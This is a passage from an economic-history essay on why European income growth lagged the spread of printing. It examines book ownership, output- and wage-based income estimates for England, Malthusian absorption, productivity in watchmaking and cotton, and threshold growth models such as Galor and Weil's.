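These figures seem to contradict the subject counts, in which religion fell below 10 per cent of books by 1800, and the Frankfurt book fair catalogue of that year, in which 94 per cent of titles were secular. Both can be right, because a title could sell a few hundred copies or many thousands. To take invented numbers, if printers issued 94 secular titles in runs of 500 and 6 religious titles in runs of 20,000, only 6 per cent of the titles would be religious, but 72 per cent of the copies would be. Families also kept religious books for generations.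 In the 1790s, village women in Auingen were still discussing a devotional work from the 1630s. Baten and van Zanden's measure has the advantage of counting editions, which gives less weight to hymn books than counting copies would.

If ordinary people had bought books to improve their skills at work, we would expect townsmen to own the most, since their occupations rewarded education most. At first men did own more than women, and townspeople more than villagers. But after allowing for wealth and other differences, Ogilvie and colleagues found that women overtook men around 1700 in the town and around 1740 in the village. By 1810 villagers owned more than townspeople. Wealth mattered surprisingly little after 1740, when a person with 10 per cent more wealth owned less than 2 per cent more books. In modern rich countries, by contrast, people treat books as a luxury and buy many more as their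 incomes rise.

How people used their books helps explain this pattern. Families displayed them in the living room beside spices and porcelain. Women carried decorated hymn books to church as part of their Sunday dress, and some villagers put prayer books in babies' beds for protection or laid pages on wounds. Book ownership fell after about 1780 and did not recover as industry began to grow, while the share of people who could sign their names kept rising.

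Two small communities cannot represent all of Europe, and lists of possessions leave out borrowed books. Still, the study badly weakens the case for using books per head to measure a whole population's skills. A high count can reflect widespread piety, as it did in these communities for two centuries without much economic growth.

### Specialist books

None of this is evidence against the value of technical and commercial manuals. If one household in a hundred owned a book on bookkeeping or mill design, the average would barely change, but that household might be the one running a mill. Ogilvie and colleagues say their results are fully compatible with those of Dittmar and Seabold. Ogilvie and colleagues doubt that books measure the skills of the general population, but leave open whether books measure upper-tail human capital, the knowledge and skill of the small group at the top, such as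 engineers and instrument makers.

Queiró provides the best test across subjects, comparing each city's growth in different periods with the books it had recently printed. With all subjects in the same equation, the effect was 0.22 for technology, 0.21 for business and finance and 0.12 for medicine, but only 0.01 for religion. Science as a whole had no clear effect, though chemistry and geology did. Because Queiró tested 14 subjects and 12 branches of science, one or two of the weaker results could easily be due to chance, but the result for technology is stronger.

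The results for business books are harder to reconcile. When Queiró separated business from finance, books on accounting, commercial arithmetic and trade had almost no effect, and finance books accounted for all of the combined effect. Dittmar and Seabold found that business education was associated with faster growth before 1600. The difference may come from the period or the method. For now, the evidence that manuals in general helped cities grow is stronger than the evidence for any one type.

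Queiró's method also assumes that producers absorb most of a new book's contents within 25 years. Assuming about 50 years instead gives similar results. If specialist books affected cities that quickly, the time readers needed to put a book to use cannot by itself explain the lag.

Total book output predicted city growth in every period Queiró tested except 1750 to 1800, when the Industrial Revolution was getting under way and book output had almost no effect. The English data are little help in explaining this puzzling exception, because London printers produced 93 per cent of English books, wherever their readers lived.

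## Whether income per person really stood still before 1800

Historians estimate early incomes either from what a country produced or from what its people earned, and the two methods have given different results for England. Estimates based on output show income per person more than doubling between 1270 and 1750. Gregory Clark's estimates, which rely on wages, show the English no better off during the Industrial Revolution than four centuries earlier.

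### Estimating income from output

Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*, explains how historians estimated output for every year from 1270, for England up to 1700 and for Great Britain after that. They calculated farm output by multiplying the area under each crop by its yield, and the number of animals by what each produced. Their sources were manorial accounts up to 1492, inventories of dead farmers' goods from 1553 to 1720, and farm accounts after that. They inferred farm output for the gap between 1492 and 1553 from prices and wages.

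For industry they used records such as cloth exports, taxes on tin and the capacity of blast furnaces. Services left fewer records, so the team measured commerce mainly by the volume of trade and shipping, and assumed that housing and domestic service grew in step with population. They then weighted the three sectors by their shares of the economy, added them up and divided by population. Their index of industry before 1700 includes the number of titles in the British Library, so the income series is not entirely independent of the book counts, but printing was too small an industry for this to matter much.

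Early estimates by Broadberry, Campbell and colleagues (2010), in *English Economic Growth*, put growth in income per person at 0.20 per cent a year from 1270 to 1700 and 0.48 per cent from 1700 to 1870. Goldstone (2021), in *Dating the Great Divergence*, calculates 0.18 per cent for the earlier period from the team's revised figures. Broadberry's more recent average of 0.13 per cent is lower because it covers 1086 to 1700, and income per person hardly changed in the first two of those centuries. Income takes almost 350 years to double at 0.20 per cent a year and about 145 years at 0.48 per cent, compared with the 47 years typical of the past two centuries.

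### Two bursts of growth

Most growth before 1700 came in two bursts, although these averages make it look slow but steady. Income per person was flat until the Black Death of 1348, which eventually killed more than half the population and left the survivors with more land and tools each. Income then rose sharply until about 1400, stayed level for 250 years, and began to rise again around 1650.

Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, tested this pattern by fitting a series of straight-line trends to the logarithm of income per person. They found that the Black Death raised income by a lasting 36 per cent but left its trend growth rate unchanged. The table gives their growth rates and, in the last column, how long income would take to double at each rate.

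| Period | Trend growth per year | 95% confidence range | Years to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1270–1663, apart from the Black Death | 0.03% | 0.00–0.06% | about 2,300 |
| 1663–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68–1.00% | about 80 |
| 1707–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21–0.33% | about 260 |
| 1822–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97–1.09% | about 70 |

On these trends, income per person barely moved in the two centuries after Gutenberg, then almost doubled between 1663 and 1822, while growth was still below 1 per cent a year.

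The confidence ranges understate our uncertainty because they measure only how closely the lines fit the series, which Crafts and Mills took as reliable. Crafts and Mills also chose the break years by eye. When they used a more flexible smoothing method, none of the differences in trend growth were statistically significant at the usual level.

### Goldstone's case for a late start

Goldstone argues that growth before 1750 was no different from earlier bursts of growth elsewhere that had faded. The economist Simon Kuznets held that in modern growth, income per person and population must rise together. By this standard, England had no modern growth in any half-century before 1750. Income per person rose by 135 per cent between 1270 and 1750, but without the half-centuries after 1350 and 1650, when population fell, it would have risen by only 12 per cent.

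After 1650, farm output grew by 0.2 per cent a year, services by 0.7 per cent and industry by 1.0 per cent, as foreigners bought large quantities of a new, lighter English cloth. Total output grew by about 0.6 per cent a year, but income per person grew by 0.8 per cent because the population fell slightly. Goldstone calculates that income per person would hardly have grown if population had kept rising at its earlier pace. This overstates the effect of population, because it assumes that the extra people would have produced nothing.

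Holland, the richest Dutch province, came closer to modern growth. Between the 1540s and the 1590s its income per person rose by 56 per cent while its population grew by 37 per cent. Income per person then stopped growing. In 1800 to 1807 it was only 4 per cent higher than in the 1590s, and it would have been even lower if the population had not fallen in the eighteenth century. Goldstone calls such a burst an "efflorescence", in which new techniques and trade raise incomes for a few decades, then the gains run out and population growth prevents any further rise.

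Holland is strong evidence that knowledge was not sufficient for growth. The Netherlands led Europe in scientific output per head in the seventeenth century and in books per head in the late eighteenth, while income in Holland, its richest province, stagnated.

Goldstone disputes the output figures for England after 1750. Broadberry's team estimate that farm output per person rose by 5.5 per cent between 1750 and 1800, while three rival estimates show falls of 25 to 35 per cent. Much of the gap comes from livestock, for which the team had few records. Their figures imply that Britain produced 84 pounds of meat per person a year by 1800, slightly more than the amount of beef and pork eaten per person in China in 2018. Studies of diets and adult heights also suggest that people were eating less well by the end of the century.

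If farm output per person fell by 25 per cent, income per person grew by 0.20 per cent a year from 1750 to 1800 instead of 0.39 per cent. Goldstone is probably right that the team's figure is too high, since the evidence on food and heights does not depend on estimates of cattle numbers. But industry and services grew by nearly 1.5 per cent a year, faster than ever before. New techniques could have raised output in those sectors while rapid population growth and slow growth in farm output held down average income.

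### Fewer bad years

Broadberry and Wallis (2017), in *Growing, Shrinking and Long Run Economic Performance*, divide long-run growth into the contributions of good years and bad ones:

growth = (share of years with growth × average rise) − (share of years with decline × average fall)

For British income per person, this gives:

- 1700–1750: (50% × 4.76%) − (50% × 4.31%) = 0.23% a year
- 1800–1870: (61% × 3.00%) − (39% × 2.73%) = about 0.8% a year

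Good years became more common, but the average rise in a good year shrank, and the overall contribution of good years to growth fell from 2.38 to 1.85 percentage points. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century only because bad years reduced it by about 1 point instead of 2. Similarly, Britain and the Netherlands overtook Italy and Spain between 1348 and 1870 by having far fewer long contractions, not by having more long expansions.

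This arithmetic does not identify a cause. Rises and falls both get smaller in any economy that becomes more stable, for example because it depends less on the harvest. More accurate records would also make them look smaller, because random errors exaggerate year-to-year changes in both directions. Such errors largely cancel out over fifty years, so they cannot explain why average growth increased.

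Goldstone adds that holding on to earlier gains was common and did not lead to further growth. Income per person in northern and central Italy was the same in 1750 as in 1500. It was about 40 per cent above England's level before 1650, but Italy did not industrialise first.

### Why wages give a flatter picture

Clark estimated national income by multiplying daily wages by a fixed number of working days, then adding rents and the income from capital. The result closely follows daily wages. If people came to work more days a year, this method misses the extra income.

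Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages*, avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments to unskilled men who worked in England on annual contracts between 1260 and 1850. They used these payments to estimate how many days a year day labourers worked. If a man on an annual contract earned 600 pence a year and a day labourer earned 4 pence a day, the day labourer would have to work 150 days to earn as much. If men could switch freely between the two kinds of work, 150 days is a reasonable estimate of the working year.

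By this method, the working year grew from under 150 days in the Middle Ages to more than 300 during the Industrial Revolution. Scattered direct evidence gives roughly similar figures, including one estimate of 165 days for the Middle Ages and one of 330 for the Industrial Revolution. If so, the usual assumption of 250 days overstates medieval incomes and understates later ones.

Humphries and Weisdorf conclude that modern growth began in the late sixteenth century, more than two hundred years earlier than most economists thought. But workers' incomes had fallen after about 1550, so the first decades of growth were partly a recovery. Goldstone points out that incomes in the 1650s were no higher than their peak after the Black Death.

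A large part of these incomes is also assumed. Employers usually provided food and lodging, which Humphries and Weisdorf valued at the price of one standard basket of goods. Shortly before 1600, the basket made up slightly more than three quarters of a worker's income, and cash made up the rest. They compared the basket with recorded payments to workers who received grain or lived elsewhere, and found a fairly good match except in the 1560s and 1570s, when the basket's value seemed too high. They also allowed for day labourers earning up to 25 per cent more than men on annual contracts, but this hardly changed the trend.

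If they are right, wages and output can be reconciled, because people earned more each year by working longer. A man who doubles his income by working twice as many days is no more productive and has much less free time. This correction shortens the lag in income but does not show that new knowledge raised productivity any earlier. However, Broadberry allows for longer hours and still attributes most of the growth between the 1690s and the 1830s to productivity.

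### Sugar, tea and watches

To measure real income, historians divide money income by the price of a basket of goods. Their baskets for early modern England consist largely of bread, beer and other long-established goods. The arrival of tea gave people something they wanted, but it did not raise measured real income because it did not lower the cost of the old basket.

Hersh and Voth, in *Sweet Diversity*, estimate what English consumers gained from sugar, tea and coffee, which took up 8.7 per cent of household budgets by 1801. They define the gain as the amount of income a household could give up and still be as well off as it would be without the new goods. One of their two methods uses this approximation:

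gain as a share of income = budget share / (2 × price elasticity)

Suppose a household has £25 a year and spends £1 of it, or 4 per cent, on tea. Its price elasticity is 0.5, so a 10 per cent rise in price would reduce its purchases by 5 per cent. If purchases kept falling in a straight line, the household would stop buying tea when the price had tripled. It would therefore have paid up to three times the price for its first cup, but only the actual price for its last. On average it would have paid twice the price, or £2 for tea that cost £1. Its gain is £1, or 4 per cent of its income:

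0.04 / (2 × 0.5) = 0.04

An index that leaves out tea shows no gain. If the elasticity were 1, the household would stop buying tea once the price had doubled, and the gain would be only 2 per cent.

For sugar, tea and coffee together, Hersh and Voth find gains of 10 to 14 per cent of income with this method. Their other method, which follows the rise in consumption as prices fell over two centuries, gives 7 to 9 per cent. Their elasticities are unreliable. One estimate for sugar implied that people bought more when the price rose, so they replaced it with an average for tea and coffee. Even so, the gain would fall below 3 per cent only if the elasticity were above 1.43, which is well above every estimate they cite.

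A gain of 10 per cent is large for three groceries, but spread over the 200 years from 1600 it adds only about 0.05 percentage points a year to growth. Some of the gain also came from Caribbean planters exploiting more slave labour, which made sugar cheaper, rather than from better technique.

Price indices can also miss improvements in existing goods. Adam Smith thought the price of a good watch movement had fallen from £20 to £1 in about a century. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2015) checked this in *Adam Smith, Watch Prices, and the Industrial Revolution*, using the reported values of more than 3,200 stolen watches in trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, between 1685 and 1810. Real prices fell by 1.3 per cent a year, or about 75 per cent over a century. According to Econlib, the fall was 2 per cent a year, or 87 per cent over a century, with a modest allowance for the better quality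 of silver watches.

Even price falls this large raise real income only slightly when households spend little of their budget on the good. If a household always spent 1 per cent of its budget on watches, a 75 per cent fall in price would raise its real income by about 1.4 per cent, and an 87 per cent fall by about 2 per cent. An index that left out the improvement in quality would therefore understate real income by only 0.6 per cent at the end of the century. For a household that always spent 1 per cent of its budget on books, a fall in price to one-twentieth would raise real income by about 3 per cent.

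Lighting is an example of the same problem. The economist William Nordhaus used its history to argue that price indices have greatly understated how much cheaper many goods became over the past 200 years, though Charles Hulten questioned the result. If Nordhaus is right, growth after 1800 was even faster than measured, which makes the contrast with earlier centuries sharper.

### How much of the lag is a measurement error

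British income per person must have grown by less than about 0.5 per cent a year on average between 1450 and 1850, so better data will not show growth at a modern rate over that period. Broadberry puts income per person in the middle of the nineteenth century at around $3,000 a year in 1990 prices, and the minimum for any society at about $400. If income had grown by 1 per cent a year for the previous 400 years, it would have started at $56, far below that minimum. Even with growth of 0.5 per cent a year, it would have started almost exactly at the minimum.

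The corrections can still change when slow growth began. The table shows their effect on the 350-year lag from 1450 to 1800.

| Correction | Where it applies | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| Output instead of daily wages | England | Growth starts around 1660, which leaves about 210 years |
| Annual incomes instead of daily wages | England | Growth starts in the late sixteenth century, which leaves about 150 years, but much of the gain came from longer work |
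| Output figures for Holland | Holland | Growth starts in the 1540s, which leaves about 90 years, but it stops in the 1590s |
| Sugar, tea and coffee | England, and probably other countries that bought them | Adds about 0.05 percentage points a year from 1600, too little to move the starting date |
| Better quality of existing goods | Mainly buyers of watches and books | Almost none |

If we count only growth that lasted while population was rising, as Goldstone does, the takeoff again dates from the end of the eighteenth century or later, and almost the whole lag remains.

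No correction yet shortens the lag elsewhere in Europe. Humphries and Weisdorf suspect that the working year also grew in countries such as France and Spain, but they tested only England. *Seven centuries of European economic growth and decline* (Fouquet and Broadberry, 2015) compares output-based and other estimates for six countries. Swedish income per person rose by 41 per cent in the first half of the seventeenth century, then fell by almost 30 per cent over three decades in the early eighteenth. Portugal's fell by about 40 per cent in the first half of the sixteenth century and recovered only partly in the next two decades. Italy was one of the two leading producers of books per head in the fifteenth century, but its income per person declined in the middle of that century and took more than 400 years to return to its earlier level.

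## How population growth, scarce land and small industries hid technical progress

Incomes can stay flat while technique improves. A growing population can use up the gains, and rapid progress in a few small industries barely raises average national income. England has the wage, population and price records to test both possibilities.

### How population growth cancels a gain

Malthusian absorption works through wages and the fixed supply of land. When better technique raises the harvest, an extra worker adds more grain, so farmers compete for workers and wages rise. Couples can then marry earlier and more of their children survive, so the population grows. Each new worker has less land or has to plough poorer soil, so he adds less to the harvest than the one before. Wages fall until the population stops growing.

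Bouscasse and colleagues turn this into an equation for the demand for labour:

w = φ + a − αl

Here w is the logarithm of the real wage, a is the logarithm of productivity, l is the logarithm of the number of workers, and φ is a constant that includes the fixed amount of land. Because small changes in logarithms are roughly percentage changes, 1 per cent more productivity raises the wage by roughly 1 per cent, and 1 per cent more workers lowers it by roughly α per cent. Given wages, the number of workers and α, productivity can be calculated as the remainder.

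α is hard to estimate because better technique both raises wages and leads to more people, so in ordinary times the effects of technique and population on wages are mixed together. The Black Death separates them because it killed workers for reasons unrelated to wages or technique. Bouscasse and colleagues compared wages and population in the 1340s with those in the 1360s and found a slope of 0.70, which means that losing a third of the workers raises wages by about a third. They skipped the 1350s because a law of 1351 had capped wages at pre-plague levels.

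A single disaster is weak evidence for a slope that has to hold for centuries. The plague may also have changed more than the number of workers, since survivors seem to have worked fewer days a year. But Bouscasse and colleagues got similar results when they estimated the slope from the whole period instead.

The same slope fits the centuries around the plague. England's population halved between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose, then recovered while wages fell. By 1630 both were back almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which they could not have done without productivity growth.

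### Productivity growth from 1600

The table gives average productivity growth per decade in three versions of the calculation. The second adds capital, such as ploughs, buildings and looms. The third, which Bouscasse and colleagues prefer, also allows land to become less important after 1760.

| Version | Before 1600 | 1600 to about 1800 | 1810 to 1860 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% | 4% | 19% |
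| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital and less need for land | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Growth of 2 per cent a decade is slow, but over two centuries it compounds to almost 50 per cent. The plausible range for the 2 per cent figure is 1 to 4 per cent, and for the 5 per cent figure it is 3 to 8 per cent.

Productivity here is a residual, so its growth includes gains from foreign trade, colonial exploitation and new forms of land ownership as well as from useful knowledge. Measured productivity would also rise if employers gradually lost the power to hold wages down.

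The starting date is only approximate. In the simplest version, the most likely decade for the break is the 1600s, but there is a 27 per cent chance that the break came after 1680. This uncertainty also matters for arguments about political reform.

### A worked example

In the versions with capital, α is the land elasticity, the percentage by which output would rise if the country had 1 per cent more land. Bouscasse and colleagues put it at 0.54 before 1760, and the matching figure for capital, β, at 0.23. If investors keep adding capital for as long as it pays, and interest rates stay the same, the equation becomes:

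w = constant + (a − αl) / (1 − β)

More workers now lower the wage by 0.54 / 0.77 = 0.70 per cent for each per cent of growth, which is the Black Death slope again. The wage stays constant when a and αl grow by the same amount. To cancel productivity growth of 2 per cent a decade, the number of workers therefore has to grow by:

0.02 / 0.54 = 0.037, or 3.7 per cent a decade.

Over twenty decades, growth at that rate multiplies the population by 2.07.

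England had no census until 1801, and before then politicians disagreed about whether the population was rising or falling. As Oeppen (2024) explains in *What was the size of the English population before the first census*, researchers at Cambridge reconstructed its size from 3.7 million baptisms, marriages and burials in the registers of 404 parishes. They adjusted the counts for religious dissenters, for babies who died before baptism and for the lack of London parishes in the sample. They tested the method on Sweden, where its estimates came close to the actual censuses from 1751 onwards.

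The next table uses population totals for round dates from *Population of England* on JetPunk, a quiz website, but *The Population of England and Europe*, from Our American Revolution, gives similar totals for 1601 and 1651. The last column applies the equation above, assuming productivity grows by 2 per cent a decade throughout.

| Period | Population | Growth per decade | Implied change in the wage |
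|---|---|---|---|
| 1600–1650 | 4.11 to 5.31 million | 5.3% | −5% |
| 1650–1700 | 5.31 to 5.20 million | −0.4% | +16% |
| 1700–1801 | 5.20 to 8.29 million | 4.7% | −6% |

The population doubled in two centuries, almost exactly as the example requires, and the implied wage in 1801 is only 3 per cent higher than in 1600. The timing also fits, because real wages recovered somewhat in the seventeenth century and stagnated in the eighteenth.

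However, this agreement follows largely from the method, because Bouscasse and colleagues calculated productivity from wages and population. Putting their productivity figures back into the equation will therefore give roughly the right wages. The example shows how much progress can coexist with flat wages, but it is not independent evidence that the progress happened.

The farm workforce provides better evidence. *The Industrial Revolution in General Equilibrium* (Harley, 2019) reports that England's population grew by some 40 per cent between 1600 and 1750, while the number of men working in agriculture fell by about 10 per cent. Each man therefore fed about 55 per cent more people (1.40 / 0.90 = 1.56), ignoring any change in diet or food trade. This calculation does not use wages, and it also points to substantial progress well before 1760.

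### Slow population growth

Malthus's argument requires higher incomes to cause population growth, and in England the effect was weak. When Bouscasse and colleagues allow for the longer working year that Humphries and Weisdorf found, they estimate that a doubling of income raised population growth by only 6 percentage points a decade. On that estimate, the population would have needed 115 years to make up half of its losses after a plague. Their main estimate of the effect is about a third as large, with a range that includes zero, and on that estimate making up half of the losses would have taken 356 years.

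Because population responds so weakly to income, faster growth of knowledge makes people richer even in a Malthusian economy. With a longer working year, the estimates become 3 per cent a decade for productivity growth and 0.49 for the land elasticity, so the population has to grow by about 6 per cent a decade to cancel the gain. People have enough children for the population to grow that fast only once incomes have doubled. In this version, progress at a steady 3 per cent a decade would eventually double incomes and then hold them there, while progress at twice the speed would quadruple them.

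The adjustment takes centuries. On the same figures, incomes would have risen by about 60 per cent in the first two hundred years, compared with roughly 120 per cent if the population had not responded. Population growth caused by higher incomes would therefore have absorbed less than half the gain.

Some of England's population growth must have had causes other than rising productivity. Oeppen dates the start of rapid growth to 1541 at the latest, when the parish figures begin. Productivity did not begin to rise until about sixty years later, and wages were falling at the time rapid population growth began. Fertility contributed more than survival to population growth between 1541 and 1851, and women's age at marriage was an important influence on fertility.

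Income better explains the population growth after 1740, from 6 million to almost 20 million in 120 years. Daily wages hardly rose until 1800, but people worked more days and so earned more in a year. The model with this longer working year predicts most of the population increase.

Any population growth lowers wages, whatever its cause. But if the population would have grown even without productivity growth, then productivity growth kept the English from becoming poorer.

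Bouscasse and colleagues argue that rapid population growth is enough to explain the slight fall in real wages between 1730 and 1800. Robert Allen also found that population growth was essential, but that slow investment contributed too. Friedrich Engels instead argued that wages stagnated in the early decades of industry because capitalists took the gains.

### Coal and the need for land

Before steam power, almost all work required land, because horses needed fodder, labourers needed food and fires needed wood. In 1700 England and Wales used 169 petajoules of energy, half of it from coal, which mostly provided heat. By 1850 they used 1,835 petajoules, 92 per cent of it from coal. Energy from all other sources had grown only from 85 to 146 petajoules.

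Land rents are the main evidence that land became less important to production. After 1760 the number of workers and the stock of capital grew very fast. If production had still depended on land as heavily as before, rents should have risen a lot, but they rose only modestly. From this, Bouscasse and colleagues infer that the elasticity of output with respect to land fell from 0.54 to 0.29 by 1860.

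When the land elasticity fell from 0.54 to 0.29, population growth cancelled out much less of the gain from rising productivity. As a rough guide, population growth of 9 per cent a decade would offset productivity growth of 5 per cent a decade at the old elasticity, but it would take 17 per cent at the new one. The English population grew by 15 per cent a decade in the nineteenth century, doubling in about 50 years. Wages could therefore rise even though the population was growing faster than ever.

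If the elasticity is held at 0.54 instead, productivity has to grow by 16 per cent a decade after 1800 to explain the same wages. At that rate, productivity more than doubles in fifty years, compared with a rise of 28 per cent at the preferred version's 5 per cent a decade. The estimates differ mostly because the preferred version counts the switch from land to coal as a change in the structure of production, separate from productivity. But the switch depended on steam engines, which are clearly useful knowledge, so 5 per cent understates what knowledge contributed to growth.

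### Checks and a rival estimate

The results, including the finding of no productivity growth before 1600, changed little when Bouscasse and colleagues used the wages of farm labourers and craftsmen instead of unskilled builders, or Broadberry's population figures for the years before 1540. Allowing for a longer working year raises the estimates of later growth to 3 and 6 per cent a decade, because productivity has to offset the extra labour as well as the extra people. In slides from November 2022, they gave 3 per cent from 1600 and 4 per cent from 1760, so the estimates vary by a percentage point or so with the details of the model.

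Gregory Clark estimated England's productivity by averaging the changes in wages, land rents and the return on capital, on the principle that a more productive economy can pay more for the labour, land and capital it uses. By this measure, England was no more productive in the middle of the nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues, by contrast, estimate that productivity was 95 per cent higher in 1850 than in 1500.

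Part of the disagreement comes from a false drop of about 22 per cent between 1540 and 1550 in Clark's 2010 series, which Clark corrected in 2016. Much of the rest comes from land rents and from the weights given to land, labour and capital. Medieval rents are very hard to measure. Between 1250 and 1500 they fall by 32 per cent in Clark's earlier series but rise by 45 per cent in the later one. Wages and population are better documented, which is a good reason to prefer the newer estimates. Allen's figures for farming also rise, by 162 per cent between 1500 and 1850.

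### Watches

Progress can also be too concentrated to show up in a national average. An industry's contribution is roughly:

contribution to national growth = share of national output × the industry's own productivity growth

Watchmaking was one of the fastest-improving industries of the eighteenth century. Most of the cost of a silver watch was labour, so when its price fell relative to wages, each worker must have been producing more. Kelly and Ó Gráda found that watch prices fell by 1.4 per cent a year relative to wages, even before allowing for better quality. They attribute this to machine-cut gears, better steel and an extreme division of labour. One Coventry watchmaker counted 102 separate branches of the trade.

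By the late eighteenth century, English makers produced around 200,000 watches a year. The median silver watch in the court records of the 1790s was worth £2, so annual output was worth about £400,000, or one shilling for each person in England. A London building labourer earned that in about a third of a day. If income per person was £20 a year (a round number for illustration), watches made up 0.24 per cent of the economy. With productivity growth of 2 per cent a year, which allows for better quality, their contribution was:

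0.0024 × 2% = 0.005 percentage points a year.

At that rate, watchmaking would have taken two centuries to raise national income by 1 per cent. The estimate leaves out expensive gold watches, but even an industry ten times as large would have added only 0.05 percentage points a year to income growth.

The formula leaves out the help an industry gives to other industries. Witnesses told Parliament in 1797 that watch and clock makers had helped build textile machines. Kelly and Ó Gráda treat this testimony with some caution, because machine building soon became a separate trade and most early machine builders in West Yorkshire came from metalworking rather than clockmaking.

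### Cotton and the Crafts–Harley revision

Cotton is the most important example. Around 1980 the economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley separately concluded that British output had grown more slowly during the Industrial Revolution than earlier estimates implied. One reason was that an older index of industrial output had given cotton too much weight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cotton output grows tenfold while all other industry grows by half. If cotton starts at 2 per cent of industry, total output rises by 67 per cent. If a statistician mistakenly gives it a weight of 10 per cent, the calculated increase is 135 per cent.

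The downward revision of growth rates also implies that Britain was richer in 1750 than historians had thought, because the later level of income is known. Crafts and Harley put the growth of output per worker in industry at only 0.26 per cent a year from 1759 to 1801. Broadberry's team more recently estimated 0.63 per cent, which is still less than half the rate in watchmaking.

Kelly and Ó Gráda cite an estimate that productivity in cotton grew by 2.6 per cent a year between 1780 and 1860. When cotton was 1 per cent of the economy, that would have added 0.026 percentage points a year to national growth, too little to notice. Harley puts all textiles, including wool and linen, at no more than about 15 per cent of national income. A sector of that size, with productivity growing as fast as cotton's, would have added 0.39 points a year. The actual contribution was smaller, but cotton's small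 size explains its weak effect much better in the 1780s than in the 1830s.

The same dilution happened within the cotton industry. The table breaks down the price of a standard piece of printing cloth, in inflation-adjusted shillings, using figures from Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles during the Industrial Revolution*.

| Part of the price | 1782–85 | 1821–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw cotton | 11.4 | 3.9 |
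| Spinning | 31.5 | 3.4 |
| Weaving | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Whole cloth | 49.0 | 14.1 |

The cost of spinning fell by almost 90 per cent, though some of that was the loss of the large profits that Arkwright and his partners had made under patent. Weaving did not become any cheaper, because weavers had no better machines until the 1820s, and its share of the price of cloth rose from an eighth to almost half. Weaving had become the bottleneck, so further improvements in spinning did less to lower the price. Halving the cost of spinning would have made cloth 32 per cent cheaper in the early 1780s, but only 12 per cent cheaper by the early 1820s.

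Many of the gains also went abroad. British manufacturers competed with one another and sold so much cloth that they drove down its price on world markets. The price of British exports relative to imports fell by nearly half between 1800 and 1850. Foreigners got cheap cloth, and Britain had to export far more of it to pay for the same amount of imported food. Harley concludes that the growth of cotton exports did little for British consumers, who gained mainly from the cheaper cloth they bought. The argument relies on simple diagrams, which Harley acknowledges are poor guides to the size of such effects.

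### The years before 1600

By the figures of Bouscasse and colleagues, English productivity did not rise in the first 150 years of printing, so population growth had no gains from new knowledge to absorb in that period. Absorption can explain at most the second part of the lag, from 1600 to 1800.

Progress in small industries could still have gone unnoticed before 1600. Productivity growth in that period was plausibly anywhere between −1 and +1 per cent a decade. If books made up half a per cent of the economy, which is probably generous, even their twentyfold fall in price relative to wages over two centuries would have raised national productivity by less than 0.1 per cent a decade, far too little to detect. But farming, building and clothmaking employed most of the population, so much progress in them would have been detectable. If the estimate of zero is right, the average worker in those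 trades was hardly more productive in 1600 than in 1450.

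## Models in which knowledge builds up before growth starts

English productivity stayed flat in the first 150 years of printing, and population growth cannot explain why. Perhaps there was not yet enough new knowledge to raise it. In a threshold model, some quantity builds up for a long time with little effect on income, then passes a critical level and growth begins.

Le Fur (2025), in *Inside the black box of population growth*, traces the idea to the 1950s. Robert Solow, Richard Nelson and Harvey Leibenstein showed how population growth could hold a country in a poverty trap, a low level of income to which it returns after any small improvement. Solow and Leibenstein thought a large enough burst of investment could lift a country out of the trap. Patrick Buttrick added in 1958 that slow changes in technology or saving could make the trap disappear, so an industrial revolution would not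 need a lucky accident. Economists now use "unified growth theory" for models that include stagnation, sustained growth and a transition between them that arises within the model.

### How long it takes to reach a threshold

Suppose that knowledge grows at a steady rate, and that income starts to grow only when knowledge reaches a critical level. The wait is:

T = ln(K* / K₀) / g

T is the wait in years, K₀ is the starting level of knowledge, K* is the threshold, g is the annual growth rate (compounding continuously) and ln is the natural logarithm. If knowledge starts at a tenth of the threshold and grows at 0.5 per cent a year, the wait is ln(10) / 0.005 ≈ 2.30 / 0.005 = 460 years. The table gives the wait for other cases.

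| Starting level | 0.5% a year | 1% a year | 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the threshold | 140 | 70 | 14 |
| A tenth | 460 | 230 | 46 |
| A hundredth | 920 | 460 | 92 |

The example assumes that knowledge is a single quantity, that nobody loses any of it, that it grows by the same percentage every year and that the threshold stays fixed. The last two assumptions greatly affect the wait. If the threshold rises by 0.2 per cent a year, the wait at 0.5 per cent growth lengthens from 460 years to about 770, though at 5 per cent it lengthens only from 46 to 48. If people instead add a fixed amount of knowledge each year, equal to 0.5 per cent of the original stock, a tenfold increase takes 1,800 years.

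This formula is also far too easy to fit to the European lag. The wait would be 350 years if knowledge grew by 0.5 per cent a year from a sixth of the threshold, K*, or by 1 per cent a year from a thirty-third of it. Nobody can observe K* before growth starts, so the formula explains nothing until someone says what the threshold is and why it exists.

### When schooling starts to pay

For Oded Galor and David Weil, the threshold is a speed of technical progress rather than an amount of knowledge. The model in Galor and Weil (1997), in *Population, Technology, and Growth*, which reached its published form in 2000, begins with a fixed supply of land:

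Y = H^α × (AX)^(1−α)

Y is total output, H is labour adjusted for skill, A is the level of technology, X is the amount of land, and α is between 0 and 1. When more people work the same land, each produces less, as in Malthus.

Parents choose how much to consume, how many children to have and how much to educate them. They try to make the following as large as possible:

c^(1−γ) × (w × n × h)^γ

Here c is the parent's own consumption, n is the number of children, h is each child's skill, w is what a unit of skill will earn when the children are grown, and γ is the weight parents put on their children's earnings. Consumption cannot fall below a subsistence level. Raising a child takes time, and more of it if the child is educated.

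Suppose that parents spend 30 per cent of their working time on children, which is enough to raise three unschooled children at 10 per cent each or two schooled ones at 15 per cent each. When technology is not changing, an unschooled child grows up with 1 unit of skill and a schooled one with 1.2. Three unschooled children have 3 units between them and two schooled ones have 2.4, so parents choose not to school their children. When technology is changing fast, the skills that children pick up from their parents go out of date. If an unschooled child then has 0.7 units and a schooled one has 1.15, the totals are 2.1 and 2.3, so parents choose schooling.

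Galor and Weil took this idea from Theodore Schultz, who had studied farmers. They also cite research on India's green revolution, in which new crop technology raised the return to schooling and more children enrolled. In the model, the rule for education is:

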